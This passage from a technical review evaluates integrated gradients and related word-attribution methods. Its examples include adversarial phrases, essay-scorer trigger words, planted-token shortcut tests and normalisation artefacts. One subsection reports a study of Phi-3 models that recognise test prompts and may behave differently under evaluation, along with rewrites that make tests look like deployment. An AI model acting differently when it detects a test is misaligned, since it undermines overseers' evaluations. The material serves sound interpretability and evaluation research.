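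The scores also pointed to some oddly influential function words. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation "next", and deleting it made the system answer incorrectly. Deleting a hand-picked list of such words from the questions that the system had answered correctly reduced its overall accuracy to 28.5%.

About 36.9% of the selected operations were the same ones the system selected for an empty question on the same table, so they hardly depended on the question. The researchers set the question's scores to zero for these operations, for much the same reason that they dropped unchanged answers in the image study.

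They then added phrases before or after the questions:

| Phrase added to the table question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "in not a lot of words" | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| "if its all the same" | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| "in not many words" | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| "one way or another" | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| "please answer" (control) | 32.3% | 30.7% |
| "do you know" (control) | 31.2% | 29.5% |

Combining the four high-scored phrases reduced accuracy to 3.3%, compared with 27.1% for the two controls. Four phrases have more chances to cause an error than two, but this explains little of the gap, because the first two high-scored phrases alone reduced accuracy to 5.6%. The controls were again shorter, at two and three words compared with four to six, so this time no control matched a high-scored phrase in length.

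### Predicting which misleading sentences work

The third system found answers in passages of text. Earlier researchers had fooled such systems by adding a sentence that resembled an answer to the question but didn't change the correct answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues took 1,000 cases that the system had originally answered correctly. The added sentence fooled it in 508 of them.

They expected a sentence to fail more often if it lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question. It failed in 63% of those cases and in 40% of the rest. These figures imply groups of about 400 and 600 cases. Predicting failure for the first group and success for the second would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 51% for always predicting success.

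The scores may explain only part of this result. A sentence that lacks an important noun usually has fewer words in common with the question, which could make it less likely to mislead any system. The right control would be sentences that lack a low-scored noun. The researchers also repaired some failed sentences by putting high-scored words back. For "Who was Count of Melfi", a sentence about the mayor of Bracco failed, but one about the mayor of Melfi worked. In several other examples, they also moved the sentence to the start of the passage, so the restored word may not have caused the change.

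Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, compared several attribution methods, which the 2018 study had not done. They tested a different model, RoBERTa, on 276 questions, each with at least four misleading sentences. They used the scores for the original passage to predict whether the model would keep its answer against all of a question's misleading sentences. The more weight a method gave to names and numbers in the question, the more resistant they expected the model to be.

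| Basis for the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always predicting the commoner outcome | 52.1% |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 58.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 61.6% |
| SHAP | 65.9% |
| LIME | 67.7% |
| Attention attribution, one layer at a time | 70.0% |

SHAP and LIME run the model on many altered copies of the text and fit a simple linear model to the results. Attention attribution applies a procedure like integrated gradients to the attention weights, so it scores pairs of words. Ye and colleagues developed the layer-by-layer version themselves. They chose the cut-off for each method to give its best accuracy on the same questions, so the figures are somewhat too high. Even so, integrated gradients was only about 3 points better than the model's own confidence, and other methods did better. The 2018 result is evidence that the scores carry information, but not that integrated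 gradients is the best way to get it.

One of their examples shows how a sensible-looking score can mislead. The model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries, and integrated gradients gave high scores to "documentary" in both descriptions. It looked as if the model had compared the two, but it still answered "yes" when the researchers changed either or both words to "romance".

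### Grading essays from an empty page

In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism*, Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) applied integrated gradients to two networks that grade school essays, SkipFlow and MANN. Their baseline was an empty essay, represented by zeros. They reasoned that it should earn a grade of zero, so the word scores should add up to the grade of the essay being scored.

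That depends on the grade the network gives an empty essay. On a story-writing task with 30 points, removing every word lowered SkipFlow's grades by 61% of the scale on average, but MANN's by only 20%. MANN gave the example essays for this task 18 or 22 points, so it probably gave an empty essay a grade well above zero, possibly because it compares each essay with graded examples in its memory, which the baseline didn't remove.

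In one of several checks on the word scores, the researchers deleted the lowest-scored 20% of words. This lowered the grade of only 18% of essays with SkipFlow and 32% with MANN, by about 1% of the scale on average. An earlier study had found that MANN's grades fell by 20% after a similar number of words were deleted at random. The comparison would be stronger if one study had run both tests on the same essays.

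In another check, rebuilding essays from their highest-scored 80% of words raised SkipFlow's grades for 80% of essays, by an average of 8% of the scale. This is puzzling because the procedure should be much like deleting the lowest-scored 20%, yet the results differed. Parekh and colleagues note that word scores change with every addition or deletion, so the two procedures may not keep the same words. Still, the difference makes it hard to say which words SkipFlow's grades depended on.

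They also replaced the top and bottom 10% of words with similar ones, which changed the grades by less than 5% on average. Since they replaced both groups together, this test can't show whether the high-scored words mattered more. Similar words also tend to have similar embeddings, so replacing even a high-scored word may change the grade only slightly.

In a follow-up, *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) tested edits first and computed word scores afterward. They used a program to search for words that changed the grades when added to any essay. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" made SkipFlow raise its grade for every essay on one task, by half the scale on average. The added words scored about three times as high as the words in a normal essay.

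This is better evidence than a hand-written phrase because the program found the words by their effect on the grade, not by their integrated gradients scores. The search used first-order estimates from gradients, though, so the two methods aren't completely independent. The word scores were also useful for detecting essays with added trigger words. A small network given only these scores did so with 94.3% accuracy on average, even though it wasn't trained on any of the test triggers.

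Two expert raters agreed that the altered essays deserved lower grades. Their judgment shows that the grading networks were wrong, but not whether the word scores were correct.

### Prompts that look like tests

Language models can sometimes tell when a prompt comes from a test, and they might behave differently when they do. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (September 2026), Singh and Chaudhary used integrated gradients to find which tokens lead two Phi-3 models to label a prompt as a test. They asked each model to answer "Evaluation" or "Deployment" and attributed the difference between the logits of those two words to the prompt's tokens.

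The top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the total signal in Phi-3 Mini, the smaller model, and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the smaller model matches surface features, such as the layout of multiple-choice questions, while the larger one uses more of the context. But concentration alone doesn't show this, since a few tokens could carry meaning and many could carry formatting. Which tokens ranked highest is more relevant, and in Phi-3 Mini they were mostly formatting cues.

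Another problem is that the baseline set every embedding to zero, including those of the instruction to choose between the two labels. Without that instruction, the difference between the two logits has little to do with recognising tests. The researchers discarded the instruction's scores, but the prompt's scores were still computed along a line where the instruction was only partly present. Keeping the instruction in the baseline would have avoided this.

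One of Singh and Chaudhary's two other sources of evidence was the explanations the models wrote when asked about their labels. Format and artificial-looking details were the main reason in 90% of Phi-3 Mini's explanations and 60% of Phi-3 Medium's. This agrees with the scores, but they acknowledge that a written explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

The other was an edit in which they collected the tokens and phrases with the strongest scores and gave a language model examples of them to use in rewriting 200 prompts. The rewriting changed the label from "Evaluation" to "Deployment" for 59.5% of prompts with Phi-3 Mini and 48.0% with Phi-3 Medium. However, they also told the rewriting model to remove testing language, replace placeholder names and make the prompt resemble a real message. Those instructions alone might have changed many of the labels. A control rewrite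 with the same instructions but no high-scored phrases would show how much the scores added.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), published the following month, has a more direct check. It applies integrated gradients to learned edits, one for each token, that change how a language model behaves. The baseline is easy to justify because setting every edit to zero restores the original model. The researchers removed one edit at a time, left the others unchanged, and compared the measured effect with that edit's score. They also compared the effect with the size of the edit, a simple alternative to integrated gradients. For the Phi-3 prompts, the equivalent would be to replace one token at a time and compare the change in the logit difference with both the token's integrated gradients score and a simpler score, such as its gradient norm.

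## Tests on models with a known planted rule

Editing a text shows how a model's output changes, but nobody knows which words the model relied on, so there are no correct word scores to compare with. Researchers can partly solve this problem by planting a rule in the training data, such as a made-up word that always means a review is negative. If a model learns the rule, the planted word should get the highest score in any text that contains it.

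Planted words are also less likely than edits to give the model input unlike its training data. Madsen and colleagues count scores as faithful only if the scores predict the effects of interventions and the model was trained on that kind of intervention. A planted rule meets the second condition because the training texts include the planted words.

### How the test works

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues modified datasets so that the correct attributions were known, and used these datasets to test saliency maps, rationales and attention. Later that year, Bastings and colleagues designed a test for word scores, and they revised it in 2022. The test uses three English datasets with two classes each. SST2 has film reviews of about 20 tokens, IMDB has reviews about ten times as long, and Toxicity has Wikipedia comments, 9% of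 them toxic.

They enlarged each dataset by 20% with synthetic examples. To make one, they took a text from the dataset, inserted tokens that occur nowhere else in the data, and set the label by a rule, whatever the text itself said. If N, P and C are three such tokens, the rules are:

| Rule | Label |
|---|---|
| Single token | N means negative, P means positive |
| Token in context | N means negative and P means positive, but only if C is also in the text |
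| Ordered pair | N before P means negative, P before N means positive |

For the two-token rules, they also inserted one of the tokens alone into some ordinary texts and left the label unchanged. These decoys make a model less likely to rely on just one token.

They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test sets in which every text followed a planted rule, the models got at least 99.7% of labels right. Models trained on the original data got 50%, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. Learning a rule lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

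The test measures precision and mean rank. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that appear in the top k places of the ranking, where k is the number of planted tokens. Mean rank is the average depth in the ranking at which all the planted tokens have been found. For example, if the rule uses N and C, and a method ranks the tokens of a review as N, "dull", "film", C, the precision is 0.5, because only N is in the top two, and the rank is 4. A perfect method has a precision of 1 and a mean rank of 1 or 2, depending on whether the rule uses one token or two.

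### Results on BERT

The table shows precision on BERT, with logits as the output. Each cell gives, in order, the results for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair. LIME here used 3,000 altered copies of each text, with the unknown-word token replacing hidden words.

| Word score | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
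| Mean of the derivatives | 0.41, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.41, 0.38, 0.41 | 0.41, 0.45, 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| IG, padding baseline | 0.79, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.28, 0.47, 0.27 | 0.36, 0.46, 0.18 |
| IG, mask baseline | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.62, 0.61 | 0.69, 0.50, 0.47 |
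| LIME | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.59, 0.78 |

The gradient norm found nearly all the planted tokens, with no difference between the L1 and L2 norms. The mean of the same derivatives found fewer than half. Using probabilities instead of logits widened the mean's range only slightly, to between 0.34 and 0.46.

For IG, the mask was the best baseline in most cases. It beat zero on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule and tied on the other two. It beat padding on all but the single-token rule in SST2, where padding scored 0.79 and the mask 0.71. On the same rule in IMDB, padding scored 0.28 and the mask 0.99. Even with the mask, IG never did better than LIME, and it matched the gradient norm only on the single-token rule in IMDB.

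The mask baseline also needed logits. Using probabilities instead lowered its precision in all nine cases, for example from 0.69 to 0.28 for the single token in Toxicity. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 did not make up for this loss and hardly changed any result, except for the token-in-context rule with probabilities, where precision rose from 0.37 to 0.48 on SST2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 on IMDB.

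### Extreme scores with the wrong sign

Precision and mean rank together show how the weaker methods failed. For the single token in SST2, the mean of the derivatives had a precision of 0.41 and a mean rank of 12. In the 41% of cases that it got right, the rank was 1. For the average to be 12, the rank in the other cases must have averaged

(12 − 0.41 × 1) / 0.59 ≈ 20.

These reviews have only about 20 tokens, so when the planted token wasn't at the top, it was usually near the bottom. The same calculation for IMDB gives about 223, again close to the length of a typical review. For gradient times input, the results are about 24 on SST2 and 257 on IMDB.

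These methods therefore seem to have given the planted token an extreme score, but often with the wrong sign. Bastings and colleagues ranked signed scores so that the largest contributions towards the prediction came first, so a large negative score counted as a miss. A norm has no sign, so it can't fail this way. Ranking the signed scores by absolute value might have closed much of the gap, but their results don't include this variant.

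IG with a mask baseline failed differently, with a precision of 0.71 and a mean rank of 2 for the single token in SST2. When the planted token wasn't ranked first, it therefore averaged about fourth place.

### A possible cause in BERT's first layer

BERT's design could explain both the wrong signs and the match between gradient times input and IG with a zero baseline, though Bastings and colleagues don't offer this explanation. BERT adds position information to each token's embedding and then applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean from every coordinate and divides by the standard deviation. For example, (1, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it becomes (−1, 1). So does (6, 8), which is the same vector with 5 added to each coordinate, and so does (2, 6), which is the vector doubled. (BERT also rescales the result with learned weights, which doesn't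 affect the argument.)

The mean of the derivatives measures the effect of raising all coordinates by the same amount. Layer normalisation removes any such change, so the true effect is zero for every token. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) describes the same property as a re-centring of the gradients. The computed mean would therefore be mostly rounding error, which tends to be larger where the derivatives are larger but has a nearly random sign. This would put the planted token at the top of about half the rankings and at the bottom of the others, roughly as the results show.

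Gradient times input has a similar problem with scale. Let u be the vector that enters layer normalisation at one position, and g the gradient there. Multiplying u by 1.01 doesn't change the output, so u · g must be zero. In practice it isn't exactly zero, because the software adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proves that the sum of the gradient-times-input scores before normalisation equals the sum after it multiplied by

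1 − variance / (ε + variance),

which is close to zero when ε is much smaller than the variance. Nearly all of the token's score disappears at this step. If one instead uses the word's own vector x and leaves out the added position information p, then u = x + p and x · g ≈ −p · g. The word's score is then just the score of its position with the sign reversed.

The same property would explain why IG with a zero baseline matched gradient times input. Suppose the line from the baseline shrinks the whole vector u at every position by the same factor t. Layer normalisation undoes the shrinking, so the output is the same for every t above zero, apart from the effect of ε. The gradient at tu is then g/t, because a step of a given size matters more when the vector is shorter. With m steps at t = k/m, the IG score of a token is

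u · (1/m) Σₖ (m/k) g = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) u · g.

The factor in brackets is about 5.2 for 100 steps and 7.5 for 1,000, but it's the same for every token, so IG ranks the tokens in the same order as gradient times input. Logits and probabilities also give the same ranking, because the output doesn't change along the line. This fits well with the results, where precision with the zero baseline was identical for both numbers of steps and both outputs. The choice of output did matter a lot with the mask baseline.

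The derivation assumes that the researchers shrank the position information along with the word embeddings, which their paper doesn't specify. If they did, the output changes only in a tiny interval next to the zero vector, and even 1,000 equally spaced steps would miss it. Comparing the total attribution with F(x) − F(b) would have shown the problem.

### Results on the LSTM

Bastings and colleagues ran the same tests on an LSTM that reads each text in both directions. The results were very different:

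| Word score | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.06, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03, 0.07, 0.06 |
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.56 |
| Mean of the derivatives | 0.28, 0.23, 0.28 | 0.25, 0.27, 0.20 | 0.59, 0.48, 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.68, 0.88 |
| IG, zero baseline | 1.00, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.99, 0.67, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 |
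| IG, unknown-word baseline | 1.00, 0.87, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.71, 0.79 | 1.00, 0.71, 0.78 |
| LIME | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 | 1.00, 0.66, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.85, 0.66 |

With the single-token rule, gradient times input ranked the planted token first every time. This is consistent with layer normalisation having caused its failure on BERT, since the LSTM doesn't normalise its embeddings. But the mean of the derivatives did badly on the LSTM too, so layer normalisation can't be that method's only problem.

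On the two-token rules, the gradient norm had a precision of about 0.5, which suggests that it usually found only one of the two planted tokens. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output.

Success with one token did not reliably predict success with two. On IMDB, the precision of gradient times input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the rule also needed a context token, and its mean rank of 212 was worse than the 161 of a random order. At least one of the two tokens must often have been near the bottom of the ranking. The gradient norm also had a low precision, 0.37, for the single token in Toxicity, but its mean rank of 2 put that token near the top on average.

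### How far the planted answer can be trusted

For the two-token rules, high accuracy doesn't show that a model uses both planted tokens, because every text in the synthetic test sets contains both. A model could get every label right by using only N or P and ignoring C, or by using only whichever of N and P comes first. The decoys discourage this in training, but the reported accuracy figures don't include a test on decoys. If the LSTM did ignore one of the tokens, a precision of 0.5 would be the correct result. On BERT, the gradient norm ranked both tokens at the top, which at least suggests that the output was sensitive to both.

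The test also favours scores that measure sensitivity. Replacing N with P reverses the label, so the output should depend steeply on that token, and the token should also account for most of the prediction. In ordinary text, saturation can make the output insensitive to small changes in a token that contributes a lot to the prediction. A method that does well on this test may therefore do badly at measuring how much each word contributes to an ordinary prediction.

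These tests evaluate only the order of the scores. A gradient norm of 5.01 for the planted token and 5.00 for "film" would count as fully correct, although the scores would suggest that the two words mattered almost equally. The norm also can't show which class the token supports. Each result comes from one trained model and one run, so some of the smaller differences in the tables may be due to chance.

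The BERT results are still strong evidence for a narrower use of the gradient norm, because its lead is too large and too consistent across nine combinations to be an accident of one run. Someone who suspects that a BERT classifier reacts to a particular token or pair of tokens should start with the gradient norm, then edit the text to see which way those tokens shift the prediction.

### Why another team found so few planted words

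Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, with much worse results. They added "dragon" to positive film reviews and "lizard" to negative ones, in 30% of the training examples. On a BERT classifier, gradients ranked the planted word first in 12.1% of cases and IG did so in 13.5%.

They averaged over the coordinates of each embedding because, unlike the L2 norm, an average has a sign. Bastings and colleagues blame this choice for the low figures. Their own results support this explanation for plain gradients, since averaging reduced precision from 99% to 41% on the most similar test. However, a large gap remains between 41% and 12%.

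Averaging is a less convincing explanation for IG, because averaging a token's finished IG scores gives the same ranking as summing them. Unless Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged before multiplying by the change in the embedding, something else must have lowered the result. The baseline is a likely cause, since IG with a zero baseline reached only 0.29 for a single token in SST2.

The two tests also differ in how they set the label. "Dragon" appeared only in reviews that were already positive, so the model could rely on "dragon", on words like "wonderful", or on both. An attribution method that ranked "wonderful" first may therefore sometimes have been correct. In the test by Bastings and colleagues, the rule set the label regardless of what the review said.

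Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether people could find planted words with these scores. Nine graduate students each looked at reviews that a model had misclassified, and could test their own texts on it. With IG scores, they identified 31.6% of the planted adjectives, names and pronouns. They identified 47.0% when they saw the most influential training examples with the important words highlighted, and 3.7% when those examples had no highlighting.

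### Later tests, including generative models

Later studies replaced the artificial tokens with more natural cues. *GECOBench* (2024) has male, female and non-binary versions of each sentence, so the words that differ between versions are the ones that reveal the class. This gives a correct answer for every word, but the answer describes the data rather than what the model uses. A model that sees both "she" and "her" in a sentence may need only one of them.

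No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the inserted-token test on a large generative model. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) came closest in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, which used GPT-2, a small generative model. They put one actor's name into some positive film reviews in the training data and another's into some negative ones. When only 0.3% of the training data contained planted names, inserting the "negative" actor's name into positive test reviews reduced accuracy from 84% to 54%.

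They didn't require the planted name to rank first, because the rest of the review still affected the prediction. They scored each of 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the planted name and once with a random name, and measured how well the absolute size of the name's score distinguished planted names from random ones. IG did worse than LIME and a new method that traces the prediction through selected attention heads. They designed the new method after studying how GPT-2 processed these same planted names, so the test may favour it. They didn't try the gradient norm, so the study doesn't show whether its success on BERT carries over to this test.

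*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tested larger models by putting the rule in the prompt. For example, "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters", while "vvv → vvvvv" shows that the rule is to add two. Each prompt had one deciding example among ten or more. The researchers added up the token scores for each example and checked whether the deciding example ranked first or in the top two. The six models came from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families and had 2 to 27 billion parameters.

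The gradient norm was usually the best of the gradient methods, and IG was the worst on all six tasks. Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, but did about as well or better when prompts contained 50 or 100 examples. Every method did poorly on three of the tasks, which concerned word choice and grammar.

Some of these failures may not be errors, because the models could often answer correctly without the deciding example. In one task, the rule was either to pick the letter at a fixed position or to pick the odd one out. Without the deciding example, Gemma 2 2B answered correctly 98% of the time when the position rule was correct and 0.5% of the time when the odd-one-out rule was. The model evidently applied the position rule by default, so the deciding example made little difference to its answer in about half the questions.

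The comparison also put IG at a disadvantage. Ye and colleagues used the gradient norm and gradient times input to explain the difference between the probability of the right answer and that of the answer under the wrong rule. They used IG to explain the probability of the right answer alone, which also depends on things both rules share, such as the answer format. With Gemma 2 2B, which has no mask token, IG did better on every task with a zero baseline than with a padding baseline.

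## What the model does between the baseline and the text

In the tests that put a rule in the prompt, integrated gradients ranked the deciding example worse than a single gradient did, although it averages gradients from the whole line between the baseline and the text. Those extra gradients help only if they reflect how the model handles text, and every point on the line except its end consists of vectors that no text produces. With a zero baseline, for example, the point t = 0.05 is the text with every embedding scaled to a twentieth of its size. The model isn't trained on such inputs, so there is no reason to expect it to respond sensibly to them.

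### Gradients along the line in LLaMA

Liu and colleagues plotted these gradients for the 1-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA-3.2. They used a sentence that mentions Columbia and took the logit for "liberal" as the next word as the output. The gradient norm at the text itself was largest for "Columbia". For integrated gradients, they used a baseline with every embedding set to zero and 20 evenly spaced points.

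Near zero, the gradients were large and fell mostly on the earliest tokens, declining roughly exponentially with position. Midway along the line, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The pattern approached the ordinary gradient norm only near the text. Because the large gradients near zero dominated the average, the final scores were skewed towards the start of the sentence and "Columbia" no longer stood out.

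Liu and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models. Plots for one sentence are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, although the method also did worse than the gradient norm in their deletion tests on LLaMA. They describe gradients at about t = 0.01, but the grid they give for the deletion tests starts at 0.05. If they used that grid for this sentence too, the scores left out the most extreme gradients.

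Some of the distortion may also come from their use of the L2 norm, since large positive and negative coordinate scores don't cancel as they would in a signed sum.

### Attention sinks

Liu and colleagues blame attention sinks, a term from Xiao and colleagues. In each attention step, softmax makes the weights that a position gives to other positions add up to one. If part of the network detects opening brackets, for example, its weight must still go somewhere when the text has no bracket. Many language models learn to put it on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens mean. Every later position can attend to them because the model processes text from left to right.

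On this account, embeddings close to zero contain too little information to draw attention away from the sinks, so the output becomes most sensitive to the earliest tokens. Liu and colleagues did not measure attention weights along the line. One test would be to keep the first token's embedding at full strength while scaling down the others, and see whether the gradients still concentrate at the start.

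Reading order alone could produce a similar pattern. Suppose the vectors are so small that each position spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. In a ten-token sentence, position 1 uses only token 1, position 2 gives half its weight to each of the first two tokens, and so on. After two such layers, the share of token j in the last position is

(1/10) × (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/10).

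That is 0.29 for the first token, 0.08 for the fifth and 0.01 for the tenth, without any sinks. This decline is gentler than the one in LLaMA, but more layers would make it steeper. The calculation also leaves out the direct route by which each layer passes a token's own vector onward.

### A derivation: normalisation near the zero vector

Neither explanation accounts for the size of the gradients near zero, but normalisation might. What follows is a derivation, not a measurement on LLaMA.

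As with BERT, a normalisation layer returns almost the same result for u and for tu, so gradients grow in proportion to 1/t. This no longer holds very close to zero, where the small constant ε dominates the layer's denominator.

Let u be the vector that enters the layer, with its mean already subtracted if the layer does that. (LLaMA's layers don't.) Let s be the root mean square of its coordinates. At the point tu, the layer returns

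tu / √(t²s² + ε) = r(t) × u/s, where r(t) = t / √(t² + t₀²) and t₀ = √ε / s.

The direction stays the same while the size r rises from 0 at the baseline to 0.71 at t = t₀ and 0.995 at t = 10t₀. If the rest of the network receives only this result, the output can hardly change after that. With t₀ = 0.001, nearly all the change happens in the first hundredth of the line.

The gradient depends on direction. For a step at right angles to u, the layer's slope is 1/√(t²s² + ε), which grows as 1/t on the way to the baseline and levels off at 1/√ε. For a step along u, the slope is proportional to

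r′(t) = t₀² / (t² + t₀²)^(3/2),

which is tiny unless t is close to t₀ or below it. A token's dot product with its gradient involves only steps along u, so it is nearly zero over most of the line. The gradient norm includes the steps at right angles, so it can be huge near the baseline.

This could explain the large gradients in LLaMA. If the norms are proportional to 1/t on a grid of 20 points, the point at t = 0.05 has 28% of the total weight, the first five points have 63%, and the text itself has 1.4%.

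A baseline made of real tokens avoids most of this growth. The midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is still 0.71 times as long as either, so normalisation makes the gradient only 1.41 times as steep. But avoiding zero doesn't guarantee better scores. In the tests with rules in prompts, Gemma 2 2B did better with a zero baseline than with padding.

### What a coarse sum misses

In the simplest case, the output is r itself, which rises from 0 to almost 1. The table shows how much of this rise a sum over evenly spaced points accounts for.

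| t₀ | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 4.6% | 51% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 0.05% | 1.2% | 51% |

Checking completeness exposes the error. With t₀ = 0.01 and 20 steps, the scores add up to 0.046, while F(x) − F(b) is almost exactly 1.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error in the total for straight lines. The same holds for any smooth route, because the coordinates' contributions at each point add up to the slope of the output along the route.

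Comparing two step counts is a weaker check. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) chose 128 steps for an image network by comparing the scores with those from 300 steps. In the last row of the table, 128 steps would capture about 2% of the rise and 300 steps about 10%. The two sets of scores would be fairly close in absolute terms even though both would be badly wrong.

Language models vary in how many steps they need. Aghababaei and colleagues give 20 to 1,000 as the usual range for transformers. Liu and colleagues were at the bottom of that range, and they report no completeness check for the LLaMA example. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tracked the numerical error at nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps. The error levelled off at about 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models. A Qwen model converged more slowly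 and less steadily, so the researchers used 1,000 steps for it. An error that has levelled off isn't necessarily small, and a sharp rise next to the baseline could be missed until the steps are fine enough to reach it.

Such a rise might explain the large errors that Achara and colleagues found with a zero baseline. When they changed the number of random samples, the coordinate scores moved by about a third of their overall size, compared with 4% when the baseline was a paired question. If the output rose only in the first thousandth of the line, 500 random points would all miss that stretch about 61% of the time. But they ran the more precise calculation only for other baselines, so the cause remains unknown.

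If the rise is near the baseline, placing more of the points there would find it with little extra computation. Other remedies change the method. *XAI for Transformers* treats the layer's denominator as a constant when computing gradients, so that gradient times input no longer collapses. It also treats attention weights as constants, because they too disturb the total. On transformers trained on film reviews and on images of digits, the scores then added up to roughly the model's output. For the digits, the totals from ordinary gradient times input had tended to fall as the output rose. But a gradient computed with parts of the network held constant is no longer the gradient of F, so the completeness proof for integrated gradients does not cover it.

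A finite sum can credit a step because the gradient is large there, even though the output doesn't change. *IG-Lens* (2026) avoids this by crediting each step with the measured change in the output. These changes add up to F(x) − F(b) with any number of steps. The method divides credit among a network's layers, so it needs only the output at the start and end of each layer. Dividing a step's credit among words would still require gradients or something similar, and the total would be correct even if the credit were divided badly.

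### Models that also pass on the raw vector

The derivation applies fully only if normalisation comes first and the rest of the network never receives the original vector. BERT's embedding block meets both conditions when the position vectors shrink along with the word embeddings. If only the word embeddings shrink, the position vectors keep the sum from approaching zero.

LLaMA normalises a copy of each token's vector, applies attention to the copies, and adds the result to the original vector. At a point well above t₀, the first layer therefore produces

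tu + A,

where A is what attention collects from the normalised copies. A is already at nearly full size, while the token's own vector is still small. As t rises to 1, the balance between them changes, so the output can keep changing along the whole line. A coarse sum would then catch the changes that come from tu and miss those that come from the sudden appearance of A.

This mixture is also unlike anything in training. At t = 0.05, a position has the usual amount of information from attention but only a twentieth of its own token's vector. That might contribute to the high scores for "and" midway along the line, but nobody appears to have tested this.

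BERT's later layers work in a different order. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies integrated gradients inside these layers. Each layer adds together its input, the result of attention and a learned constant vector, then normalises the sum. When the input shrinks to zero, the constant remains, so the sum need not approach zero and the effect is again partial. Suzuki and colleagues still list as a limitation that straight lines may leave the range of inputs the model was trained on.

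### Zero vectors in training

A training experiment gives some indirect evidence that zero vectors destabilise gradients. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models repeatedly on small collections of mathematics and code. To reduce memorisation, they replaced some of the easily predicted tokens with a fixed vector. The gradients frequently exploded, sometimes to infinity, when that vector was zero, but not when it was the average embedding.

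This fits the derivation, since normalisation is steepest at zero and the average embedding generally has some length. But the derivation gives a large but finite gradient, so something else must have contributed, such as a number format that can't hold very large values. The observed gradients were also taken with respect to the model's weights, as in training, rather than the embeddings. Wang and colleagues don't identify a cause.

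The result is a reason to try the average embedding as a baseline, but steadier gradients may not produce better word scores. In the comparison of four baselines on BERTAgent, the zero vector and the average embedding did about equally well in deletion tests.

### A correct total with the wrong shares

A defender of integrated gradients can reply that these problems are numerical. Completeness holds for any path from the baseline to the text, however strange the points along it, so a user who gets the wrong total can take more steps until it is right.

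More steps do fix the total, but they can't ensure that the right words get the credit. Take an invented classifier for a text with the words "Columbia" and "and". Let a be the strength of "Columbia", from 0 at the baseline to 1 at its full embedding, and let c be the strength of "and". The output is

F = a + 6(c − a)a(1 − a).

In a real text, each word is either present or absent, so a and c are 0 or 1. The second term is then zero, so F = a. The output is 1 if the text contains "Columbia" and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not it contains "and".

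Along the straight line, a = c = t. The slope with respect to c is 6t(1 − t), which averages 1 between t = 0 and t = 1. The slope with respect to a is 1 − 6t(1 − t), which averages 0. Integrated gradients therefore gives "and" a score of 1 and "Columbia" a score of 0.

The scores pass the completeness check because the two slopes add up to 1 at every point, which makes the total exact with any number of steps. A single step, taken at the text itself, gives scores of 1 for "Columbia" and 0 for "and", which match the effect of deleting each word. With more steps, the scores match those effects less closely.

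The normalisation example has a similar problem. Real text always gives r close to 1, but nearly all of the change in the output occurs at smaller values of r. A coarse sum misses that change, while a fine sum includes it and divides it among the words according to how the network responds to normalised vectors too small to come from any text.

Madsen and colleagues object similarly to tests that replace tokens with zero vectors. These vectors lie outside the training data, so the change in output reflects how the model extrapolates and may not show what the token does in ordinary text. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline depends on that extrapolation for both the output at the baseline and the gradients along the line.

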